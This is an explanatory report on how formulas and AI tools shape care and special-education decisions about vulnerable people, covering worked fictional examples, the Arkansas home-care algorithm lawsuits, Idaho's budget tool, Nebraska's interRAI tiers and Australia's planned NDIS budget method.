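# AI in adult social care and special education: the risks of value-laden recommendations about vulnerable people

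## How decisions about care and special education are made, and where AI enters them

Adult social care is help with daily living for older and disabled adults, at home or in residential care; some countries call it long-term care or home-based care. Special education is teaching and support adapted to a child's disability, usually under a legal entitlement. In both, a public body has to find out what a person needs, decide whether the need is great enough for public support, set the amount of support, and record what it is for. Councils, disability agencies, care providers and schools now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, such as scoring needs, setting budgets, summarising conversations, drafting plans and monitoring for falls at home. Some of the work is factual, but much of it involves judging what matters in a person's life, or who should come first when there isn't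 enough help for everyone, and data alone can't settle those questions.

The two are hard to separate in practice, so an example helps. Ruth is a fictional 84-year-old woman who lives alone in England and has arthritis and early dementia.

### An older adult, from referral to complaint

Ruth has a fall, and her GP contacts the council. According to Age UK's *Paying for care and support at home*, a carer, GP or district nurse can refer someone with their permission, or the person can ask for help themselves. Whether the fall points to a need for care is a judgement, but the threshold for an assessment is low. Under the *Care Act 2014*, the main statute on adult social care in England, a council must assess any adult who appears to need care, whatever it thinks of the level of their needs or savings. Suffolk County Council's *Referrals to adult social services*, a reply to a freedom of information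 request, gives a median wait of 33 days for an assessment in 2024/25 and a longest wait of 290 days.

The next step is the needs assessment, in which an official or professional establishes what help a person requires. The assessor has to cover how Ruth's needs affect her wellbeing, what outcomes she wants in daily life, and whether care could help her reach them. Some of this is factual, such as her being unable to lift a full pan, and some depends on her own values, such as caring more about cooking her own supper than about having a spotless kitchen. Under the Act, a council starts from the assumption that the individual is the best judge of her own wellbeing. The assessor still has to use judgement when what Ruth says conflicts with what they see, for example if she says she is eating well but her fridge is empty.

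Ruth may also refuse the assessment. The council then does not have to assess her unless she is at risk of abuse or neglect, or she lacks the mental capacity to refuse and an assessment would be in her best interests. Mental capacity is a person's ability, in law, to make a particular decision at a particular time. Ruth may therefore have the capacity to choose her meals but not to sell her house, or to make a decision in the morning but not by evening. When she lacks capacity, someone else decides in her best interests and must consider her wishes, feelings and values.

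The eligibility threshold is the level of need above which a person is entitled to publicly funded support. Under the *Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, Ruth has to meet three conditions:

- her needs arise from, or relate to, a physical or mental impairment or illness;
- because of them she is unable to achieve two or more of ten listed outcomes, such as eating properly, washing, using the toilet, keeping up relationships and getting to local services;
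- as a consequence there is, or is likely to be, a significant impact on her wellbeing.

A person also counts as "unable" here if she can do something only with help, in significant pain or distress, at some danger to herself or others, or far more slowly than normal.

"Significant", on the other hand, has no legal definition. The government's *Care and support statutory guidance* gives the word its everyday meaning and illustrates it with two men, John and Dave. Both are 32 and autistic, live with ageing mothers who do the housework, and cannot hold eye contact. John is out of work, lonely, and would like to join a chess club. Dave has a job that wastes his gift for numbers and enough online friends to suit him. Only John is eligible. They have much the same difficulties in company, so the decision depends partly on their circumstances, partly on what each of them wants, and partly on an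 official's view that Dave's frustration at work is minor. That view is defensible, but another assessor could easily disagree.

Even where to set the threshold for help is a choice. According to Shelter's *Eligibility for care act support*, before April 2015 each council decided whether to help people with critical, substantial, moderate or low needs.

The council then sets Ruth's personal budget, which section 26 of the Act (*Personal budget*) defines as a statement of what it costs the council to meet her needs and how much of that she and the council each pay. Many councils get a first estimate from an allocation formula, a rule or statistical model that turns assessment answers into hours of care or a sum of money. According to Waltham Forest Council's *Personal budgets*, the London borough converts eligible needs into points and points into an estimated budget, taking into account the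 total resources the council has available. Devon County Council's *Estimated budget* lists among its principles that the council does not reduce the final estimate for affordability. If the same assessment went through both formulas, part of any difference between the estimates would come from the councils' different views on whether one person's budget should shrink because the council is short of money.

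The estimate is a starting point, and people can argue for a higher or lower figure. In one of the government's examples, Andrew wants to replace a council-contracted agency that charges £13.50 an hour with one that charges £18 but would send the same care worker each time, at hours that suit him. The council agrees and raises his weekly payment from £67.50 to £90. It can look up the prices, but it has to judge whether the same care worker and more suitable hours are worth an extra £22.50 a week.

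Ruth's care plan records what support she will get, how she will get it, and what it is meant to achieve. Writing it requires judgement. Having a care worker cook for her is safer, but having one stand by while she cooks on a gas hob leaves her more control, and the council must keep any restriction on her freedom to the minimum necessary. A later review can count the visits she received, but deciding whether they are doing her any good also requires judgement. If she disagrees with a decision, she has a right to a written record of the assessment and to written reasons on eligibility. She can also complain, though the council itself handles the complaint. Parliament provided for a separate appeals system. The update log for the Department of Health and Social Care's *Care Act 2014* (2016), the collection of documents that includes the guidance, lists that system as under review, and no later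 entry up to October 2026 changes this.

### A disabled pupil

Leo, also invented, is nine and autistic and goes to a public school in the United States. The main decisions in his case concern his individualized education program (IEP), the legally binding US document that sets a disabled pupil's goals, services and accommodations, such as extra time or a quieter room. A team that includes his parents writes it. The steps are roughly similar to those in Ruth's case.

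| Step | Mostly fact | Mostly judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Leo walks out of class three times a week | Whether this suggests a disability or a bad term |
| Assessment | His test scores; what an observer saw | Whether the scores show his ability or his mood that day |
| Eligibility | His diagnosis | Whether it affects his schooling enough to call for special education |
| Hours | Minutes of speech therapy he has now | How many are enough, and whether he should leave class for them |
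| Plan (the IEP) | His present reading level | What he should aim for this year |
| Review | Progress against each goal | Whether slow progress calls for more help or an easier goal |
| Appeal | What the school promised and delivered | Whether that was adequate |

Leo's position differs most from Ruth's when it comes to the plan. Ruth can usually say what she wants from her care, but Leo's parents and teachers largely decide for him whether he spends the year on reading, making a friend or learning to take the bus. A low aim set when he is nine may shape what his next school expects of him.

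### Ten hours and two people

Suppose a home care agency has one worker with ten hours a week free, and two people could use them. The council legally owes both of them enough support to meet their eligible needs, so nobody should have to choose between them, but in practice one will get support before the other.

One is Ruth, who is unable to achieve six of the ten outcomes. The hours would keep her fed and clean, but her condition won't improve. The other is Omar, 58, who has had a stroke and is unable to achieve three. His occupational therapist expects that with ten hours a week of supported practice, he could do two of those three alone within six months. Ruth was referred 14 weeks ago, but a hospital stay delayed her assessment, and the council finished it only three weeks ago. Omar was referred nine weeks ago, and the council finished his assessment seven weeks ago.

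Ruth gets the hours if they go to the person in greatest need, but Omar gets them if they go where they do the most good and good means regained independence. Even a seemingly neutral rule, such as giving them to whoever has waited longest, depends on when the wait starts, because Ruth has waited longer since referral and Omar has waited longer since assessment. The Local Government Association's *Understanding the management and monitoring of waiting lists in adult social care* attributes differences in how waits are measured partly to differences in how councils define and record the start and end points.

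Everyone here agrees on the facts, but "Give the hours to Omar" is a value-laden recommendation, meaning that it depends both on the facts and on a view of what matters or who should come first.

Using software does not avoid this problem. Suppose a program ranks people by a score, with *a* points for each outcome a person can't achieve, *b* points for each ability the person would probably regain, and *c* points for each week since referral. Ruth scores 6*a* + 14*c*, and Omar scores 3*a* + 2*b* + 9*c*. If we ignore waiting time by setting *c* to zero, Omar ranks higher when *b* is more than one and a half times *a*. Measurement can't show whether a regained ability *ought* to count for one and a half times as much as an existing need, but the program can't rank Ruth and Omar until *a*, *b* and *c* have values.

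The same is true when nobody has set the weights explicitly. A statistical model fitted to past decisions reproduces the priorities past officials applied, including ones they would not have wanted to write down. A chatbot that names Ruth has ranked her above Omar even if no one, including its makers, can state the rule. Splitting the hours five and five or tossing a coin is also a rule. A tool that only sets out the facts does differ from one that makes a recommendation, but a summary that leaves out Omar's prognosis already tilts the decision towards Ruth.

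### Four kinds of AI

Councils use allocation formulas and scores at the eligibility and budget steps, or earlier, when they sort referrals by urgency. Many are plain arithmetic on questionnaire answers. *Exploring the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, published by IMPACT, a UK centre that promotes the use of evidence in adult social care, records that some members of its discussion networks objected to calling such things AI at all. Their objection to the word is reasonable, but formulas belong here because they can set Ruth's hours whatever they are called. They also make values unusually easy to find. The official guidance contains no hierarchy of needs, but a points table that gives more for toileting than for loneliness creates one.

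AI transcription tools record and transcribe a conversation, and usually also draft a summary or an assessment from it. Kingston Council in London uses one called Magic Notes for care visits and staff supervision. These tools are used during the assessment, when most of the facts enter the record. IMPACT notes concerns about inaccuracies and "assumptions" in the summaries, which practitioners then have to edit out.

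Plan generators draft the care plan or the IEP from a form or a transcript. The Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025) lists software that records an assessment and then creates a care plan from it. A plan has to state what the support is for, so the generated draft already includes aims.

Monitoring devices are wearables and home sensors that track sleep, falls or trips to the toilet and send an alert when the pattern changes. The number of trips is a fact, but whoever sets the alarm level has to judge how unusual a night must be before a stranger calls the person's family. That judgement is a trade-off between the person's safety and their privacy.

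(There are also chatbots, voice assistants and a few companion robots. They matter here mainly where a chatbot decides which team, if any, sees a request.)

Most of the newer transcription tools and plan generators rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes text in reply to instructions. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are LLMs. An LLM writes its reply a fragment at a time. It uses patterns from its training to calculate which fragments are likely to come next, then picks one, usually with an element of chance, so the same notes can yield different drafts. This process doesn't guarantee that the text is true, and a draft can contain a false statement about Ruth that reads as fluently as a true one.

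### Why mistakes cost more here

If the summary of Ruth's assessment records her as "managing meals independently" when she said she manages toast, the error could affect every later decision, because eligibility depends on the assessment, the budget depends on the eligible needs, and the plan has to fit the budget. Someone near the threshold who loses one of two qualifying outcomes could get no funded care at all.

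Ruth also can't go elsewhere if the council is her only way of paying for care, and she may hesitate to complain about people she relies on to help her wash. Her right to a written record helps only if she can compare the record with what happened, and because she has dementia, she may not remember what she said. Fluctuating capacity makes this worse. A recording captures one conversation, perhaps on a good day, but the eligibility regulations require a council to consider fluctuating needs over as long a period as it takes to assess them accurately. Leo can't check his own IEP, though his parents may be able to if they have the time and can follow the language.

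### The case for using it anyway

The present arrangements have problems too. ADASS (2026), the association of directors of adult social care in English councils, reported in its survey of directors that more than 400,000 people were waiting for an assessment, care, a direct payment or a review, and that care budgets were overspent by £715 million. Waiting nine months for someone to come can harm Ruth, just as an error in her record can. The sector is also short of staff. Skills for Care, which gathers workforce figures, put the vacancy rate at 6.2% in 2025/26, or about 96,000 empty posts on any given day. Peart (2026), in *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead*, notes that this is the lowest rate since 2015/16 but still around three times that of the wider economy.

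Paperwork takes up some of the time those staff have. Conwy Council in Wales reported a 64% fall in administrative tasks with Magic Notes, according to IMPACT. Decisions can also be inconsistent, because two conscientious assessors can interpret a loose word like "significant" differently and reach different decisions about the same person. A formula gives the same result whenever the recorded answers are the same. It can't correct for two assessors recording different answers, but people can inspect its weights, and they can't inspect an assessor's hunch. AI may also help the people seeking support. In IMPACT's *Local Network on Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care*, members describe tools that explain complicated letters, and a person who understands a letter has a better chance of contesting it.

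It is hard to tell how much of this promise the tools deliver. Lobont (2026), in *Clear the fog*, finds that the evidence is piecemeal and that little is known about whether or how care providers are using AI. IMPACT reports a concern that many of the supporting studies are small and linked to the developers. Its networks also heard that no local authority had yet saved money or cut staff numbers through AI, and that one trial of a referral tool failed because the cases were too complex and a person had to proofread the output for translation errors.

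## Arkansas: a formula that cut home care hours

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person should get. People who lost hours sued the state several times. Officials had to answer questions about the algorithm under oath, and the lawsuits revealed much about how it worked and where it went wrong.

The algorithm set care hours in ARChoices, a home care programme for older people and for adults with physical disabilities. The programme is paid for by Medicaid, the US health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund together. People qualify only if their disabilities are severe enough for a nursing home, and the programme aims to help them avoid moving into one. *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that brought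 the lawsuits, cites state estimates that care costs an average of $18,170 per person in the programme and $50,100 in a nursing home or other institution.

Until 2013, a state nurse visited each person, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of home care to give them. That year the state introduced ArPath, a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours. From 2016, nurses only asked the questions, and a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) set the hours. InterRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers, had designed the tool, and a software company ran it for the state.

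*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes what this meant for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, wash and use the toilet. She had 56 hours of help a week, the most the old rules allowed. An aide came in the morning, at lunch and in the evening, and Dobbs then lay for 11 hours where the aide had left her. In 2016 an assessor typed in her answers and told her she would get 32 hours. Her condition hadn't improved, and neither woman seems to have understood the reason for the cut. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the cases, told Lecher that nurses were saying, "It's not me; it's the computer."

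### From answers to hours

Legal Aid's fact sheet and Lecher's article between them give the steps:

1. A nurse asks the questions and records the answers. For everyday activities, the answer is a score from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), with 3 for "limited" and 4 for "extensive" assistance.
2. The software picks out about 60 of the answers. The rest have no effect on the hours.
3. It runs those answers through something like a flowchart. Some of them concern treatments, such as a ventilator, or diagnoses, such as multiple sclerosis. Others concern how much help the person needs to move in bed, use the toilet and eat. Every route ends in one of 23 groups.
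4. The software looks up the weekly hours for that group. Everyone in the group gets the same number, and the nurse can't change it.

Here is a much simplified version of the formula, with invented numbers and an invented woman, Joan. It uses only four activities. For each activity, a score of 0 to 2 earns one point, a 3 earns two, and a 4 or more earns four. People with 11 or more points in total get 37 hours of care a week, and people with 8 to 10 get 26.

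| Activity | Joan's first assessment | Joan's second assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in bed | Score 4, 4 points | Score 4, 4 points |
| Getting on and off the toilet | Score 4, 4 points | Score 3, 2 points |
| Using the toilet | Score 3, 2 points | Score 3, 2 points |
| Eating | Score 1, 1 point | Score 1, 1 point |
| Total | 11 points | 9 points |
| Weekly hours | 37 | 26 |

Joan loses 11 hours of care a week, or about 48 a month, because one answer changed by one step. She may be a little stronger, or a different nurse may have a different idea of "extensive". If a neighbour scored 4 on all four activities, for a total of 16 points, the same change would take her to 14 and she would lose no hours. The size of the loss depends on how close a person's score is to a cut-off, and hardly at all on how much more she can do for herself.

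In the real formula, too, scoring a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a handful of items meant that some people lost dozens of hours a month, according to Lecher. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor and the president of interRAI, did not dispute this and replied that any such system has people at the margin. De Liban also said that a person who caught pneumonia could end up with fewer hours because the illness moved them to a different branch of the flowchart, but Fries denied this.

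The formula also lowered the maximum hours for most people. Before 2016 the maximum in practice was 48 hours a week for older people and 56 for younger ones. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in June 2018 that most people could get fewer than 40 under RUGs, with more for those who met special criteria such as needing a breathing machine or intravenous feeding. The official maximum was now 81 hours, but nobody had qualified for it by September 2016. Someone in Dobbs's position could therefore lose hours even if no one had made a mistake.

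The algorithm sets the proportions of care, so that one group might get two or three times as much as another, but the state decides the actual number of hours. It could give two groups 15 and 30 hours or 25 and 50, depending on how much it is willing to spend and what sort of life it thinks the hours should allow. The output was therefore a value-laden recommendation with the force of a decision, although it looked like a measurement. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data on which it based the hours.

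### How many people lost hours

The usual summary, that the formula cut care for 4,000 of 8,000 people, is about right. The state's own review in May 2016 found that 47% lost hours. The Associated Press (2018) put the programme at about 8,000 people and the Democrat-Gazette, a month later, at 8,800, so between 3,800 and 4,100 people lost hours.

The size of the cuts is much less certain. The state told the court that it kept no regular statistics on them, and it produced no figures on how much people had lost or gained. Officials said that a substantial share of people had gained hours, and they may well be right. About 100 people went to Legal Aid in the first year or so. Most had been getting 40 hours or more and faced cuts of 20 to 60%, but people with large cuts are the most likely to seek a lawyer. Accounts of the case also cite an average cut of 43%. According to Justia's *Arkansas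 Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary of a later ruling, the plaintiffs reported that figure for their own hours, so it doesn't describe the programme as a whole.

Ethel Jacobs's case became the best known. She was 90, bedridden with advanced dementia, and fed through a tube, and aides looked after her while her son was at work. The formula cut her allotted care by 24%, from 46 hours a week to 35, but she seems never to have gone without the hours. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that the reduction was on hold while she appealed, and that a judge then ordered the state to keep her hours unchanged until the case was over.

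Others did go without help. De Liban, their lawyer, writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* of people who lay in their own waste, developed bed sores because nobody turned them, and missed medical appointments. Nobody seems to have counted such cases, but one would expect them when a person who can't move loses a third of her help.

### The errors

In October 2016 Jacobs's case came to trial in federal court, and Fries testified about how the algorithm worked. De Liban asked whether he could work out someone's group by hand from their assessment. Fries tried it with Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software was using the wrong calculation. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, it had put Jacobs in a less severe group than she belonged in.

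The software company had installed a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes. Fries later told the state that this had lowered the result for about 19% of people in the programme. He didn't consider it an error, since New York used the same version, and he called the choice between the two versions very marginal. Either version may have been a defensible design, but Arkansas hadn't chosen to leave diabetes out, and its officials apparently didn't know about the omission.

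Nobody defended the other fault, the company's incorrect coding of cerebral palsy. It produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The company's president called it "an error on our part". In emails that Lecher saw, state officials discussed whether people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to the hours they had lost, until one official wrote that compensating those people felt like the right thing to do.

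Some mistakes were in the assessment answers. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person had no feet. A nurse with the power to set hours would presumably have ignored that answer, but the software couldn't detect anything odd about it.

Anyone could appeal, but at one point before the ruling, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. To win on the substance, a person with diabetes would have had to discover that the software ignored diabetes. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they couldn't explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. A lawyer exposed the error by questioning the tool's inventor in a trial that took hundreds of hours to prepare.

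### What the courts decided

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), decided on 1 November, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas upheld Jacobs's claim about notice, ruling that the state could not reduce her hours until it had properly explained why. The court rejected her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards, meaning rules definite enough for a person to find out and apply. In July, the judge had also refused to stop the state using the assessment tool. Jacobs died a week after the judgment.

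The ruling covered only her, but the department promised in court to fix its notices for everyone. It began listing which answers had changed since the previous year, then went back to using the formula. Dobbs briefly got her hours back, then lost them again. The state later restored them while she was appealing, without saying why. A better explanation helps someone whose answers are wrong, but it does little for someone whose answers are right and whose group is assigned too few hours.

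In January 2017 seven people sued in state court on a different ground, that the state had not given the public proper notice when it adopted the formula. Judge Wendell Griffen protected the seven from cuts while the case went on, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled for them. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he found that the public notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change. He barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted a proper rule.

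The same week, the department got a panel of lawmakers to approve an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. Griffen suspended the rule within days and held the department in contempt of court. In April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5–2 because an emergency rule was a lawful way to comply with his order.

Meanwhile the department said that it had no way to assess anyone. In June 2018 it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people overdue for an annual assessment. By October it had held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen had lifted the ban. The backlog had by then grown to almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments. People applying for the first time had to wait during the dispute, though Legal Aid argued that the state could have sent nurses to decide,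 as it had before 2016.

The court barred the algorithm until the state had followed the procedure for adopting it, then allowed it again, though De Liban writes that a court threw it out. None of these rulings settled whether 35 hours were enough for Jacobs or whether the formula distributed hours fairly. The closest any court came was in 2017, when the Supreme Court agreed that losing the hours would cause the seven irreparable harm.

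### The successor and the settlement

The state stopped using RUGs anyway and moved to a different method in January 2019. De Liban, in a later instalment of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, describes the new system as simpler but still algorithmic, and says that it found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care. RUGs had moved people between groups, but the new tool could make them ineligible. By April 2019 about 30 people had told Legal Aid that they had lost their place, some because their needs were now too slight and others because they were too extensive.

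Three of those affected sued. Each had appealed at once and asked to keep their care during the appeal, as the US Constitution entitles them to do, but the state cut it anyway, and they went without home care for several months. They sued officials personally, because people who sue a state over lost benefits generally can't get money from the state itself. The officials claimed immunity and lost, and lost again on appeal in December 2022. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* gives the terms of the 2023 settlement. Each of the three received $120,000, and the other $100,000 went on legal fees and costs. The state also agreed to continue care automatically during an appeal unless the person opted out, which probably matters more than the money, because previously even a person with dementia had to know that she could ask for her care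 to continue.

### The case for the formula

Arkansas said that nurses' discretion had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the new assessment was more objective. The argument is serious because assessors do differ, and the extra hours a sympathetic nurse gives one person may reduce the budget for another. People in the programme replied that the state had shown no evidence that nurses were biased, and it doesn't seem to have published any.

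Fries added that a formula lets officials allocate a limited amount of care using a research-based rule, and that whether everyone should get more is a separate question. He said he advises states to let people already in a programme keep their old hours or to change them gradually, and to give staff some room to adjust the formula's result. He said Arkansas officials didn't listen.

The federal government went further than Fries. In June 2018 George Failla, an official at the agency that oversees Medicaid, told the state by email that it could not let nurses allocate hours at their discretion. The agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, and Failla wrote that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban answered that federal regulations didn't require an algorithm, that nurses had set hours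 with the agency's knowledge until 2016, and that the state's question to Failla had been short and slanted. Still, the state had some reason to think that if it went back to nurses, it might lose the 70% of the budget that came from the federal government.

The value of the formula's consistency depends partly on how much assessors' answers vary. De Liban says he found wildly different scores for people whose condition hadn't changed, while Fries says studies suggest this is rare. A formula with cut-offs can also make a small disagreement between assessors matter more, as it did for Joan. A nurse choosing Joan's hours herself might have cut only one or two.

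The software's mistakes were consistent as well. It left diabetes out for everybody, always erring in the same direction, whereas a nurse who forgets that diabetes makes care harder affects only the people she visits. But Fries could rerun Jacobs's answers during a trial and get a different result, which proved that something was wrong. Being able to rerun the formula is an advantage over a nurse's judgement, but it helps only if someone who understands the formula checks it, and in Arkansas nobody did until Jacobs's family sued.

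### Idaho's budget tool

A court in Idaho had already gone further than the Arkansas courts would. Idaho used software to set yearly budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, and some of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows that the software started everyone at a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer on a form. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, among other adjustments.

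The state started with 3,512 people's records to build the tool, but so many had errors or gaps that it could use only 733. (The court puts the loss at 66%, but its own figures give 79% unless one leaves out the records the state discarded first.) State officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10 to 15% of people. At first a person could reconsider the computer's figure, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered were raised before the state abolished this step. That is a high rate of correction, but it can't be applied to all budgets, because people who were content with theirs had no reason to ask.

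The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which the Constitution forbids. It ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. It also ordered a plan to make sure everyone had a suitable person to help with an appeal, and to let people use their own scoring booklets as evidence. The state had kept the booklets out of hearings, citing the publisher's copyright.

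Arkansas had to explain its formula and adopt it properly, and Idaho also had to show that its tool worked. But even the Idaho decision did not address the question of values. A tool can accurately predict what the state has usually spent on people like K.W. even if the state has been spending too little.

### What has happened since

Osman, Paul and Weil's *Calculated Need*, a study for the research group Upturn, found that every US state now uses automated tools to help decide who is eligible for home care under Medicaid. It compared the rules in five places and found that the same person could qualify in one and not in another, although all five apply the same federal standard. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports that consultants building Nebraska's formula offered to adjust it, if the state wished, so that fewer existing recipients would qualify.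 One consultant called the idea of clear-cut eligibility "a myth".

Osman and colleagues conclude that no such formula can be good. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that where the line falls is a political choice. Their Missouri example suggests that the choice of formula matters a lot. Missouri published a draft in 2018, and Upturn and others tested it before it took effect and projected that more than half of the people receiving care would lose it. The state changed the draft, and the final version removed far fewer people. Of the checks in these cases, only this test caught the problem before anybody lost care.

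Nebraska has been doing some of what Arkansas did since July 2025, using interRAI tools to place people with developmental disabilities in budget tiers. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) covers the first 4,570 reassessments. Of these, 53% left the person in the same tier, 24% moved them up and 17% moved them down. Arkansas never published anything this complete. In Nebraska, a supervisor also reviews every reduction, but it is unclear whether reviewers tend to overrule a computer.

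The department makes a better argument for consistency than Arkansas did. Under the old system, people were reassessed mainly when their team asked, and nobody had a reason to ask when needs had fallen. Reassessing everyone each year removes that bias. But more people also lose money, because only about 10% of the old reassessments had ended in a lower tier. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 people had cuts, while 717 gained access to services as the state worked through a long backlog.

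National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a suit on behalf of Nicholas Bessey, whose funding Nebraska decided to cut by 35% although his condition hadn't improved. His lawyers argue, as Legal Aid did in Arkansas, that the state neither explained the cut nor adopted its criteria through a proper rule. *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled* (Bamer, 2026) reports that two parents told a state committee in September that officials had made typing errors when copying interRAI's table of weights, which could move nearly $68,000 from one person to another. The department said it would look into this.

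Parents also objected that the tool gives people less if they live with their families. Nancy Enstrom, who is 74 and looks after her 51-year-old daughter, said officials had told her that her daughter would be in a higher tier if she lived elsewhere. Someone decided that a mother's unpaid work reduces what the state owes her daughter, and Enstrom receives that decision as a score. One could defend it, because the money might go to a person with no family, but it is a decision about who should carry the burden of care.

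An outside review of the Nebraska system is due in spring 2027. A committee member asked whether the state would stop reducing people's funding until then. Tony Green, the director responsible, refused because the increases would continue and the state would have a budget problem without the cuts to offset them.

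## Australia: support budgets generated by computer

Australia plans to set disability budgets by formula for far more people than Arkansas or Nebraska did. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), a government body, gives each participant a plan with a budget and pays out more than $50 billion a year (all sums here are in Australian dollars).

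NDIA staff already use software to draft and cost plans, but they can amend a draft before they finalise it. Under a planned system called new framework planning, an assessor would interview the participant, and a calculation would turn the answers into a budget. The government first meant to start in mid-2026, but the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives a new date of 1 April 2027, and the change will take several years to reach everyone. Barrett's *AI in the NDIS* cites a report by the news site Crikey that senior technology staff at the agency had warned that the policy design was in chaos. The new system hasn't set anyone's budget yet, so most of the criticism is about what it could do.

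### From an interview to a budget

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning*, a fact sheet, covers the calculation. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, describes the interview, based on an internal staff briefing that The Guardian had seen. Together they give these steps:

1. An NDIA assessor interviews the participant about their daily life and the help they need. The interview follows the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), version 6, and is for people aged 16 and over.
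2. The participant also answers a questionnaire about their personal circumstances and surroundings. People with more complex needs may have further assessments, for example for equipment or changes to their home.
3. The assessor checks the information with the participant and writes a report.
4. An official called the delegate applies the "budget method" to the report. This is a set of rules for working out the funding for each type of support.
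5. The participant gets a plan. They can move part of the money between types of support, but they have to spend the rest on the specific things the plan names.

The budget method varies by type of support. For help at home, it estimates the hours a person needs and multiplies them by an hourly price. For help taking part in the community, it places people at relative levels of need and gives each level an amount. Funding for equipment and home modifications depends on a quote or a benchmark price, and policy sets some other amounts.

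Suppose the report on Priya, an invented participant, finds that she needs 20 hours of help a week at home, and the price is $70 an hour. That comes to $72,800 a year, and Priya can check both the hours and the multiplication. The report also puts her at level 3 for community support, which is worth $15,000. She can check very little about that amount, because someone has to choose what each level is worth, as Arkansas officials chose the hours for each of their groups.

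The department says it is still developing and testing the details of the budget method. The public therefore doesn't know how much each answer will count, where the cutoffs between levels will be, how the method will turn assessed needs into hours, or what each level will be worth in dollars. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning* (2026), a summary of its consultation, people said they did not understand how I-CAN scores would feed into budgets and asked how AI or computer systems would help set those budgets.

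Priya's budget will also depend on cost, because the 2026 bill requires the minister to consider the scheme's financial sustainability when making the budget rules. It is reasonable for a government to do this, but if Priya sees only the total, she can't tell how much of it reflects what she needs and how much reflects what the government thinks the country can afford.

### Approving a budget and changing it

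At the online staff briefing on 13 November 2025 for several hundred NDIA employees in Queensland, one employee asked who would decide a participant's funding. Desmond Lee, the general manager running the session, said it would not be the assessor. A director then explained that the generated budget was "not a recommendation". The delegate could accept the assessment behind it or ask for a replacement, but could not change the figure.

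The NDIA told Lyons that I-CAN "is not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Two weeks later it promised in *a new way of planning* that plans would "always be approved by real people".

Both accounts can be true. Suppose a delegate receives a budget of $90,000 for a man who needs someone awake in the house at night, and she thinks he needs $120,000. If she can amend the budget, she enters $120,000 and gives her reasons. If she can only accept or reject the assessment, a replacement assessment should fix the problem when the assessor forgot to record his need for support at night. But if the report describes that need correctly and the formula allows too little money for it, a second accurate assessment will produce $90,000 again.

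So a delegate with the power to approve budgets can catch errors in the record but not in the formula. That power would not have helped the people in Arkansas whose diabetes the software ignored, since their answers were right. It may also tempt a conscientious delegate to seek an assessment that exaggerates the man's needs, because that would be her only way to get him a better budget.

The official documents are consistent with what the director told staff. According to the agency's update, a budget must come from applying the rules to the assessment report, and the department's fact sheet describes these as rules that NDIA staff have to follow. That leaves a delegate little room to choose another figure. An earlier minister, Bill Shorten, had promised that automation would neither replace manual approvals nor prevent modifications, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay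 but with "human element"*. The system described at the briefing keeps manual approvals but does not allow modifications.

The same problem arises on appeal. The independent Administrative Review Tribunal can now change a participant's plan itself. Lee told staff that, according to the agency's legal advice, the tribunal would in future be able to order another assessment, which the agency would have to carry out. Lyons's *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (2025) reports that agency executives confirmed to a Senate hearing that most participants would no longer be able to appeal their total funding to an outside body.

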